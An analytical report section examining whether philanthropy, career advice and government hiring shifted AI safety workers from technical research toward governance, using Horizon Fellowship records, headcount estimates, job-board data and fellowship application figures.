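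There is no comparison group of similar people who went without advice. 80,000 Hours could have created one in 2018, when 3,800 people joined its waiting list for advising. It estimated that about 10% of them, or roughly 380, were the kind of applicant it most wanted to advise. It advised 217 people that year, selecting those it thought it could help most. If it had picked at random from the strongest applicants, it could have compared those it advised with the rest a few years later and seen whether advice made people with technical backgrounds more likely to enter policy.

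## Fellowships that paid people to enter policy

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, DC, pays people to enter policy, whereas 80,000 Hours could only advise them to. The Horizon Fellowship covers the salaries of people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies while they work for up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. If philanthropic money drew technical researchers into policy, this program is one of the most likely places to find them.

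### How the Horizon Fellowship works

Applicants for the 2027 Horizon cohort answer written questions, sit interviews, give references and complete a short paid work test, according to Horizon's call in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). They don't need policy experience, but strong candidates usually know their technology well from jobs, courses, research or serious independent study.

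Accepted fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works, practice writing memos and analyzing policy, and finish with a weekend in Washington. They then spend April and May looking for a host. The fellows decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Nearly all find a place, and most get several offers. They usually start work in the summer. The host directs their work, and Horizon pays for it.

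A fellow with a doctorate or at least three years of relevant experience gets a base salary of $130,000, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Junior fellows, who can only go to think tanks, get $78,000. Senior fellows, a level Horizon added for this cohort, get $190,000 or more. The first term lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for everyone else.

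In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he did not want a low salary to put people off, but also did not want to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. Base pay for the middle level has since risen by 24%.

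### An Open Philanthropy project

Zwetsloot got the idea while hiring staff for CSET in 2019. He kept meeting people who understood the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and hiring policy people and teaching them basic AI was often easier. He thought government was losing good technical people this way, and he knew of few programs to send them to.

He therefore set out to move technical people into policy, as the last link of the impact-story explanation describes. But he meant scientists and engineers in general, most of whom were presumably not doing AI safety research.

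Open Philanthropy, which knew Zwetsloot through CSET, agreed to try the idea as its own Technology Policy Fellowship and had him run it. In January 2022, it recommended $2,869,940 for a first cohort of 15 people, ten in AI and five in biosecurity. That is about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the program. The money went to the fellows and some of their hosts because Zwetsloot did not yet have a nonprofit to receive it.

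This was ten months before ChatGPT's release, so the funder was not responding to the surge of official interest that followed. Open Philanthropy's call for the second cohort, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, gives a short theory of impact: AI and biotechnology can profoundly shape society, and US policy will shape both. The call doesn't name a policy for fellows to promote. Instead, applicants had to propose a specific policy idea that the US government should pursue and explain why it would do good, according to the essay prompts that the organizers listed in an exchange with applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Technology Policy Fellowship*.

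The prompt is direct evidence that applicants gained from having a theory of impact, although an ordinary think tank might well ask the same question. Zwetsloot expected many of the benefits to be "a little bit more nebulous and long-term", because they would come from having enough people around who could answer policymakers' questions about technology. When the Chronicle asked for highlights of the first year, he described a fellow who had helped run a federal program that gave out free COVID tests and masks, an example with no clear chain of steps from a grant to lower AI risk.

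All 15 finalists in the first cohort found hosts, so some offices wanted technical staff before ChatGPT was released. But accepting a fellow whose salary someone else pays is much weaker evidence of demand than creating a position.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a European equivalent, the seven-month EU Tech Policy Fellowship. It recommended $461,069 to the nonprofit Training for Good for two cohorts of the fellowship and for the nonprofit's general costs.

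### Politico's investigation

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 article in Politico, found that Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licenses for companies developing advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, for two congressional committees, and at think tanks including RAND and CSET.

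The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Bordelon quoted several critics of the practice. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would shift lawmakers' attention from bias, misinformation and lost privacy to speculative disasters. She also expected licensing to protect a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

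Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had close ties to both companies. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from.

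Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organization had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even when the program was still its own. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees, and he argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct anyone to a particular congressional office.

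Both men pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress. One of those groups, TechCongress, placed its 16th cohort in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. That cohort had 15 members, the same number as the first cohort of Open Philanthropy's program.

The claim about screening is weaker for the program's early days. In an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also welcomed ideological diversity and did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Another essay prompt in *Technology Policy Fellowship* asked how an applicant's interests and plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals, so applicants could easily tell what the funder cared about.

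Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of the $12.0 million listed for 2023. It is not listed as a donor in 2022 or 2024, when nearly all the money came through donor-advised funds, which let people give without being named as the donor in such filings. Horizon may have found new supporters by 2024, as Zwetsloot said it needed to, but the filings don't identify them.

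The 2023 grant is worth nearly two-thirds of the total value of governance grants that the genealogy dataset records for that year, though the dataset may not include it.

The critics and Horizon disagree about how the fellowship affects policy. In the critics' account, a funder pays a staff member who then helps write a law the funder wants, which is the kind of short, direct path that funders like, according to the impact-story explanation. In Horizon's account, a better-informed staff member helps an office do whatever it already wanted to do, which may or may not make AI safer. Horizon told the Chronicle that it turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

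The offices mostly supported Horizon's version in their replies, although they had reasons to play down an outsider's influence. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee later hired, had worked largely on an existing law about computer chips and science. Bordelon identified no provision that a fellow had added to a bill. He reported that both supporters and critics attributed the network's growth largely to Washington's severe shortage of staff with technical knowledge.

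### Growth in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Robert Schmad reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones. He focused on limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. According to Horizon's profiles, two fellows had worked on such limits, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other, a data scientist, at the agency that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

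Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped write it. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI or against heavy regulation.

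Horizon kept growing after the change of administration in January 2025. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected another 35 in 2026, its largest cohort yet. In 2026 it also recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible.

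Officials who had lost interest in AI safety could still want people who understood AI, and Congress itself was paying for few of them. As late as October 2026, no member of the House seemed to employ anyone directly to work only on AI, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*

Horizon Institute for Public Service has a separate program, the Career Accelerator, that supports people before they have a policy job. Horizon's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes part-time remote training and mentoring, with grants of up to $100,000 per participant, for people who want to work in AI policy. One participant, quoted in the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), said the program had made it possible to move from science to technology policy.

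### What the fellows did before

Open Philanthropy published biographies of all 15 members of the first cohort. Of the ten AI fellows, five came mainly from technical work or study, four already worked in or near policy, and one had trained in both.

| AI fellow | Before the fellowship | Placement | Main background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Katz | Engineer at Nvidia; astrophysicist | Senator Martin Heinrich | Technical |
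| Matt O'Shaughnessy | Doctorate in machine learning | Carnegie Endowment | Technical |
| Hadrien Pouget | Machine learning researcher, then a master's student in technology policy | Carnegie Endowment | Technical |
| Siddarth Srinivasan | Doctoral student in computer science | Brookings Institution | Technical |
| Michael Yang | Doctoral student working on algorithmic fairness | Center for Democracy and Technology | Technical |
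| Lisa Einstein | Master's student in computer science and international policy | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Both |
| Di Cooke | Doctoral student in war studies; AI governance researcher | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Policy |
| Krystal Jackson | Technology fellow at CSET and the Census Bureau | CSET | Policy |
| Joseph Keller | Head of congressional relations at a psychologists' association | Brookings Institution | Policy |
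| Julia Pan | Adviser to startups on selling to government | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Policy |

The fellowship recruited more technical people than 80,000 Hours' published policy cases would suggest, but few of them came from AI safety. Katz had helped the Department of Energy use supercomputers, Srinivasan studied quantum information and machine learning, and O'Shaughnessy developed mathematical tools for finding structure in data.

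Pouget is the clearest candidate for someone technical safety lost to policy. He had done machine learning research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group concerned with the worst possible outcomes from AI. But he had already left research to study technology policy at Cambridge before the fellowship, so it did not prompt his move. Yang would also count if technical safety includes fairness, but he too was already interested in policy and had advised science students on it. The five biosecurity fellows had worked mainly in health, journalism and arms control.

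So only one or two of the 15 had done anything that might count as technical AI safety research. If every later cohort had the same mix, about 8 to 15 of the roughly 115 fellows up to 2026 would have done such research. The estimate is rough because it rests on one small cohort and on short biographies that may leave out earlier work. Even so, 15 people over five cohorts is too few to explain much of a shift across the field.

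Individual cases from later years are just as mixed. Jack Titus, an AI fellow in the second cohort, had taught high school philosophy and studied economics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fellow, AI Policy*. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* reports that O'Neil, a biosecurity fellow, had enrolled in a master's program because he wanted to move toward policy. Another fellowship, run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, took a professor of public administration and a working software engineer in 2026, according to the institute's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

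### Would they have gone into policy anyway?

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. The fellows interviewed for it all said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge warned, however, that it was too early to judge Horizon's effect on careers with confidence.

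Horizon's own figures are slightly lower. In its call for the 2026 cohort, Horizon reached 100% only by counting graduate study as well as policy jobs. A year later, in the call that Binghamton University published, Horizon reported that over 90% of alumni were in full-time policy and government jobs.

One would expect a high rate given how Horizon chooses people. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that a program like his has to select people willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. Applicants also have to want a policy job enough to go through months of training and interviews, and a host has to want them. If 90 of 100 fellows were in policy three years later, and so were 70 of 100 equally strong applicants whom Horizon narrowly turned down, the fellowship would have changed the careers of only about 20 fellows.

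Horizon could make this comparison, because it has the names and scores of the people it rejected. Those with technical backgrounds would be the most useful to follow. If most of them went into safety research, the fellowship was drawing people away from that research, but not if most found other policy jobs or stayed in industry.

Some participants would probably have entered policy later without help. Another member of the Career Accelerator, quoted by the La Follette School, had expected the move to take years and started a policy career within months. Horizon presumably chose the quotation to attract applicants, but it describes someone who had already decided on policy. The program did not draw this person away from technical research, but it saved them time, which is a real benefit if important decisions are a few years away.

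### A paid route into technical research

People can also get paid to try technical safety work. Waters describes one such fellowship in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). It runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and is open to researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. Fellows receive a stipend, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI expects them to produce a result such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, on subjects that include robustness and the oversight of AI agents.

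Horizon's support can last four times as long as the OpenAI fellowship and comes with more help finding the next job. But researchers have many other programs to choose from, since most of the field's full-time fellowships support research, in governance as well as technical safety. Technical researchers also get money from outside philanthropy. OpenAI pays for its own fellowship, and a US defense science fellowship supported O'Shaughnessy's doctorate before Open Philanthropy paid for his year at a think tank. Philanthropists may well have subsidized policy more per person, but policy did not necessarily receive more money overall.

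The same salary is also worth more to some people than to others. Zwetsloot said that Horizon's pay was nowhere near what its fellows could earn in the private sector, and Founders Pledge describes government hiring as slow and hard to navigate. The fellowship makes it easier for an engineer at a technology company to move into policy, but it probably still means a pay cut. For a new doctoral graduate who wants to do safety research but cannot find a funded post, $130,000 and a nearly certain placement in Washington could be reason enough to choose policy, even if the case for it was no more convincing than the case for research.

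## Counts of people and jobs

Case histories and fellowship cohorts cover a few dozen people. A headcount of the whole field could show whether governance grew relative to technical research, though not what anyone would otherwise have done. Stephen McAleese has made two such counts. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones, well above the commonly accepted figure at the time of about 100 researchers in total.

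In September 2025 McAleese published new totals of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit that counts two half-time workers as one. By these totals, technical staff doubled in three years, non-technical staff quintupled, and the non-technical share rose from 25% to 45%. Most of the rise may come from McAleese listing more organizations, but if the growth is real, the field shifted sharply toward governance.

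### Working the count backward

McAleese searched for organizations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He looked at their websites, staff pages and published work, and guessed how many people at each worked on AI safety. His first version of the 2025 list had 70 technical entries and 45 non-technical ones. The non-technical category is broader than governance, since it includes advocacy groups, forecasters and 15 people at Open Philanthropy.

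To estimate earlier years, he assumed that each organization had employed its 2025 staff ever since its founding. He then fitted growth curves to the results, which gave about 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Those rates make it possible to work back from 2025 to 2022:

- Technical: 600 ÷ 1.21³ ≈ 339 FTEs
- Non-technical: 500 ÷ 1.30³ ≈ 228 FTEs

The non-technical share in 2022 would then be 228 out of 567, or 40%, and the increase over three years would be about five percentage points, compared with 20 using the published totals. The other 15 points come from replacing the old estimate of 100 non-technical staff with one more than twice as large, presumably because McAleese found organizations he had missed the first time.

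The 30% rate is also rough. McAleese found that a straight line fitted non-technical growth well, which implies that about the same number of people were added each year and that the percentage rate fell as the field grew. A simpler check is to add up the staff of the organizations on his list by founding date, after dropping the smaller of two entries for the same technical group. Organizations that existed by 2022 account for about 396 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs. This makes the non-technical share 43%, almost the same as the 44% the list gives for 2025.

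In December 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, and that three-quarters of them were technical. Earlier that month, it had estimated 300 people, two-thirds of them technical. The governance share fell from a third to a quarter because 80,000 Hours had changed its method. The new estimate combined three calculations, which disagreed widely.

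| Estimate for 2022 | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's count at the time | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| His 2025 totals, worked back at the fitted growth rates | 339 | 228 | 40% |
| His 2025 list, organizations that existed by 2022 | 396 | 294 | 43% |
| 80,000 Hours, from a database of AI safety organizations | 196 | 151 | 44% |
| 80,000 Hours, adapting an estimate that included more academics | 580 | 100 | 15% |
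| 80,000 Hours, adapting McAleese's 2022 count | 267 | 81 | 23% |

Governance's share for this one year ranges from 15% to 44%. That range is wider than the change between McAleese's two totals, so the headcounts can't establish that the share rose after 2022. They also can't rule out a rise, because the second and third rows depend on his assumption about past staff numbers.

### Errors in the list

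That assumption produces large errors for growing organizations. The Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training group, is one of the largest non-technical entries, with 40 people and a founding date of 2018. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024. McAleese's method therefore gives GovAI about twice as many people in 2018 as it had six years later. On the technical side, the method likewise gives Anthropic 40 safety researchers from the year it was founded.

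The list implies that about 60% of staff were non-technical in 2020, before many new technical groups lowered the share. That figure is not credible, but it helps explain why one reader of McAleese's graphs concluded that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety. Between 2020 and 2025, technical staff on the list roughly quadrupled while non-technical staff roughly doubled. The reader thought governance had also grown more slowly over the last three years, but non-technical staff on the list grew slightly faster in that period, by 66% compared with 55% for technical staff.

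McAleese probably also undercounted the safety teams at AI companies. He listed 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, counting only teams that he thought worked on safety full-time. One commenter put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40, and McAleese conceded that his numbers for fast-growing companies could be too low. If these three companies actually had twice as many technical safety researchers as he listed, the non-technical share in 2025 would be 42% instead of 45%.

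Some of the non-technical headcounts are too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, estimated that only about a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The employee expected the same problem at other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Counting only a quarter of the staff at these two institutes lowers the non-technical share to about 40% in 2022 and 43% in 2025. Both institutes were founded before 2022, so the correction lowers the 2022 share more and makes the shift toward non-technical work slightly larger.

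Many people are missing from both columns. Academics who study the safety of AI systems often don't call their work AI safety, and people outside the listed groups have written a large social science literature on AI policy. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions to past years had all been upward and suggested that the 2025 totals might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. An undercount of that size would not affect the share if both columns were low by the same factor, but nobody knows whether they are.

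The founding dates are more reliable than the staff numbers and show where new non-technical jobs appeared. Organizations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs on the list. Three government bodies, the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, account for 85 of those 195. The UK institute also has 50 technical staff, more than any other organization on the list, so government hiring added both technical and non-technical jobs.

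MIRI's turn from research to advocacy hardly changes the totals in a field of 1,100 people. The list shows ten technical researchers at MIRI until 2024 and five people in advocacy from then on.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026.

### Vacancies

Job advertisements are dated, so they can be counted by year without reconstructing past staff numbers. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), the average number of AI-related roles on the organization's job board rose from 63 a month in 2023 to 105 a month in 2024, an increase of 67%.

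The total number of vacancies 80,000 Hours published on the board rose only 6% over the same period, from 5,210 in 2023 to 5,498 in 2024. If the two sets of figures are comparable, AI's share of the board rose from about 15% to 23%. The board had grown much faster before then, from 1,820 vacancies in 2020 to 4,317 in 2022, but 80,000 Hours did not divide those totals by cause or career path.

AI employers wanted research skills more than any others throughout 2023 and 2024. Demand for policy skills increased after mid-2023 and stayed high. 80,000 Hours noted that the increase coincided with its decision to rank governance first among career paths, but it made that decision in August 2024, about a year after demand began to rise. The timing suggests that the job market influenced the advice more than the other way around.

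Nonprofits posted the most AI roles on the 80,000 Hours job board for most of the period, though companies and governments both briefly overtook them in early 2024. The nonprofits' lead may partly reflect that 80,000 Hours works closely with other nonprofits and may miss good jobs elsewhere. It also got better at finding vacancies over the years, and its staff decide which roles to list and which skills each one needs. If they came to think more highly of governance, they might list more governance jobs even if the job market hadn't changed.

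*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security roles on the board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of these postings, 43% are labelled for research skills, 24% for policy skills and 21% for software engineering. A posting can have several labels, and almost half of those labelled for policy are also labelled for research. About 13% of all postings are labelled for policy but not research.

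| Type of employer | Postings | Policy skills | Research skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 75% | 40% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 30% | 47% |
| Universities | 229 | 22% | 86% |

More than half of the postings came from employers not classified by type, many of them small companies. The British institute asked for software engineering in a third of its postings, compared with 12% at other public bodies.

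Because the analysis combines three years of postings, it shows how common policy jobs were but not whether they became more common. The earlier series begins in January 2023, so the board's data cannot show whether policy was already gaining before then. Later totals will also be hard to compare, because in July 2026 80,000 Hours removed mid-career and senior roles unrelated to transformative AI and slightly widened its criteria for early-career ones, as explained in its *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026).

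### Safety hiring at AI companies

Philanthropists have little influence on hiring at AI companies, whose job postings lean heavily toward technical work. Of 645 postings at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, nearly half listed information security, 39% listed software engineering, and 90 (14%) listed policy.

Anthropic alone posted 253 of these jobs, about 100 of which called for research skills. That is hard to reconcile with McAleese's count of 40 technical safety researchers there, even allowing for repeated advertisements, staff who left, and security or policy research that he would not have counted as technical safety. This is another reason to think his 2025 total understates technical work.

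In the year to early 2025, 80,000 Hours saw fewer safety-related job postings at OpenAI but more at Google DeepMind.

If companies hired mostly technical people while nonprofits and governments hired more policy staff, then any tilt toward governance was strongest where philanthropists or governments paid the salaries. The impact-story explanation predicts this for the jobs philanthropists funded. We would also expect it from the work itself, since a company building AI systems needs engineers and a ministry needs people who can draft rules.

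### Applicants and places at GovAI

GovAI's three-month fellowships for people entering the field offer a longer record from one organization.

| Year | Applications | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 12 |
| 2023 | 670 | 24 |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 |
| 2026 (planned) | – | about 100 |

The number of fellows rose almost sevenfold between 2022 and 2025. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the 2025 figure as 81 in its account of the program and 74 in the director's introduction. Applications rose much faster, reaching more than 14 times the previous year's total in 2024. GovAI accepted about one applicant in 270 that year, compared with one in 28 in 2023.

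GovAI noticed more mid-career and senior applicants trying to move in from neighboring fields. The 9,000 extra people probably came mostly from outside AI safety, since the entire field had perhaps a thousand workers. Wider advertising or quicker applications may also explain some of the jump. The 2023 level was not unusual. *Hiring Retrospective*, an account of that year's ERA Fellowship, which covered several causes, reports 31 fellows, or 5% of applicants, which implies about 620 applications.

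GovAI said it received more than 100 times as many applications in 2024 as three years earlier, so it must have had fewer than 100 in about 2021. Applications therefore grew at least sevenfold between then and 2023. Some of that growth probably came before ChatGPT, but the reports include no 2022 figure to show how much. In absolute terms, nearly all of the increase came after 2023.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) clearly shows the link to outside demand, describing policymakers waking up "quite abruptly" to AI's potential and more openings for governance roles than ever before. But GovAI could offer more places only because donors paid for them, and as of early 2024 Open Philanthropy was its largest funder to date. The number of applicants is therefore a better measure of what people wanted to do than the number of fellows, which partly reflects what funders chose to support.

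According to GovAI, about 60% of the fellows had a longer-term job in governance a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary posts or other work, including AI safety work outside governance. At least a few people therefore moved in the opposite direction to the one the impact-story explanation describes. This report has no figures from technical programs for the same years, so GovAI's growth could be typical of AI safety training as a whole. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the supply of young technical researchers as strong and identifies a greater need in policy for experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy skills.

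### Courses

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit founded in August 2022, runs part-time online courses on AI safety, with separate tracks for alignment and governance. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* reports more than 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses in roughly the first two years, and its *Technical AI Safety* puts the number of people it has trained since 2022 at more than 10,000. Neither figure includes a breakdown by track, which would show what newcomers wanted to learn before they had committed to a career.

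The course dates are a little more helpful. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, a notice with a deadline of January 5, 2023, announced a governance course for early that year. The organizers had therefore planned the course before most of the political events of 2023, and they expected it to attract a different mix of people. BlueDot Impact redesigned both the governance and alignment courses later that year.

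BlueDot has data that could be used to test for diversion more directly than any headcount. Its staff followed up the 342 people accepted onto a 2022 alignment course, all of whom had chosen to study the technical problem. Only 18 had been working on AI safety when they started, but by early 2024, 123 were doing so more or less full-time. BlueDot looked up each person's later career but published only the total, not how many went into policy. If 40 of the 123 had gone into policy, that would be good evidence that people with a technical interest were changing direction, while a figure of five would suggest that diversion was rare, at least among people who began with an alignment course.

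### Growth before 2023

The clearest evidence of a shift before 2023 comes from outside the AI safety community. *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* uses more than four million advertisements for AI-related jobs between 2018 and 2023. Advertisements seeking ethics and governance skills grew rapidly over those years, both in number and as a share of the total. Employers now seek more than 100,000 people with these skills a year, and demand is most concentrated in finance and information services.

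Most of these jobs have little to do with catastrophic risk. A bank can hire someone to check its lending software for bias without a grant from Open Philanthropy or any concern about extinction. But these jobs were growing in number while AI safety funders were making their early policy grants, so some people who entered the field may have been following the wider job market.

Across 22 countries, an average of only 0.9% of AI-related job advertisements used the phrase "responsible AI" in 2025, up from almost none in 2019, according to Gentle's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*. The Netherlands had the highest share, at 1.7%.

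Inside the AI safety community, the evidence for the earlier years is thinner. Of the 45 non-technical organizations on McAleese's list, 25 had been founded by 2022, including GovAI and CSET, so governance was already a substantial part of the field before ChatGPT. But the number of technical groups on his list grew faster than the number of non-technical ones between 2020 and 2022. McAleese also counted researchers who listed AI governance as a subject on their Google Scholar profiles. There were 45 in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, but some of the increase must come from established academics who adopted a newly popular label.

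## Government demand and changed views of the risk

Applications to GovAI's fellowships rose fastest after 2023, as governments were setting up their own offices to deal with advanced AI. People who entered governance in those years may simply have been responding to job openings. They may also have changed their minds about how dangerous AI is, regardless of what funders and career advisers recommended.

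### Governments become employers

In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Senators and their staff took notes. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, attended and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, only about a year after ChatGPT's release. Britain opened its AI summit at Bletchley Park two days later. Each country created an AI safety institute that year, and the European Union set up its AI Office in 2024.

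The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that governments can regulate AI effectively only if they understand it better. The institute's job was to gather evidence about the most advanced systems and supply technical tools for regulation, but it had no law to enforce. The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act and can demand documents from companies, order them to correct problems and fine them.

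Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives staff numbers for 2025 and starting budgets for the British and European bodies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a later staff count for the European office. The British plans come from DSIT, the ministry responsible for the institute, and the American figures come from IFP, a think tank in Washington.

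| Body | Created | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute | 2023 | £100 million to start; £60 million a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical |
| US center, originally the AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026 | – |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | €46.5 million | More than 125 in 2025, later more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit |

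The British institute alone had about 160 non-technical staff in August 2025. McAleese's list, published a month later, has only 85 for the British, American and European bodies combined. Some of the 160 presumably worked in operations rather than policy, and he undercounted the institute's technical staff too. Even so, governments probably account for more of the growth in governance jobs than they do in his figures.

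Governments also wanted technical people. The EU's AI Office advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 but did not advertise for legal and policy officers until that December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) announces about 40 more contract posts for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals in 2027, if the budget allows. The two units that will do most of this hiring currently have 71 staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so the new posts would expand them by more than half.

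The Commission's technologists can come from fields such as interpretability, model alignment and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). A technical safety researcher would have the right background for several of these jobs, so government vacancies can draw people out of research even if no philanthropist pays them and no adviser recommends the move.

Government pay makes recruitment harder. Transformer found that the AI Office recently advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Hiring also took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. But Simon Möller left Google for the office's safety unit, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. They probably took large pay cuts, so belief in the work explains their moves better than money does. Irving became the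 institute's chief scientist and now leads the alignment organization Resolution, so technical safety did not lose a researcher when he joined the government.

### What the public money bought

The dataset that shows a 46-fold rise in governance grants also suggests that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its entries for public bodies total about $339 million, nearly twice Open Philanthropy's itemized grants. The largest are $159 million for the British institute and its research funding, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, and $36.5 million for a Canadian institute. But the total for all philanthropists over the whole period is still larger, at roughly $415 million, so governments can have overtaken them only in yearly amounts.

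That lead may have been short or never have existed. Coefficient Giving's commitments of $351 million in 2025 alone exceed what the dataset records for all governments in all years. The British institute's budget is due to fall from the £66 million DSIT allocated to £60 million a year for the four years to 2030. If governance keeps growing quickly, other sources will have to fund the growth.

More than half of the $339 million went to technical work. Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU supplied $76 million of the $96.7 million that the dataset lists for evaluations. ARIA and two American science agencies spent another $104 million on technical research programs. The sorting is crude. It counts the EU AI Office's entire $9.8 million as evaluation money, even though the office employs lawyers, and puts most of the British institute's money under field-building, although testing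 models is one of the institute's main jobs. A more careful sorting could raise or lower the total for technical work.

Government demand therefore raises governance's share of the field only if governments hire a larger proportion of policy staff than other employers do. The British institute, AISI, may have done so. About 36% of its staff were technical in August 2025, compared with 55% of the whole field in McAleese's count. It has since reported more than 100 technical staff, but without a new figure for total staff.

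### Interest before 2023

The Bletchley summit cannot explain 80,000 Hours' 2017 guide to AI policy careers, CSET's founding grant in 2019 or the first technology policy fellowships in 2022, because they all came before it.

But governments were already interested in AI before 2023. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the US Congress created a national security commission on AI the following year. The 80,000 Hours article on US policy careers noted that the United States was looking to AI to preserve its military advantage. The armed forces were already using it for cybersecurity, logistics and image processing, and were testing it in drones and undersea warfare. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours expected the national security agencies to get involved in advanced AI, and it described the government as "somewhat keen to hire" people with relevant expertise. It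 revised the article in July 2023, so some of these remarks may date from after ChatGPT's release.
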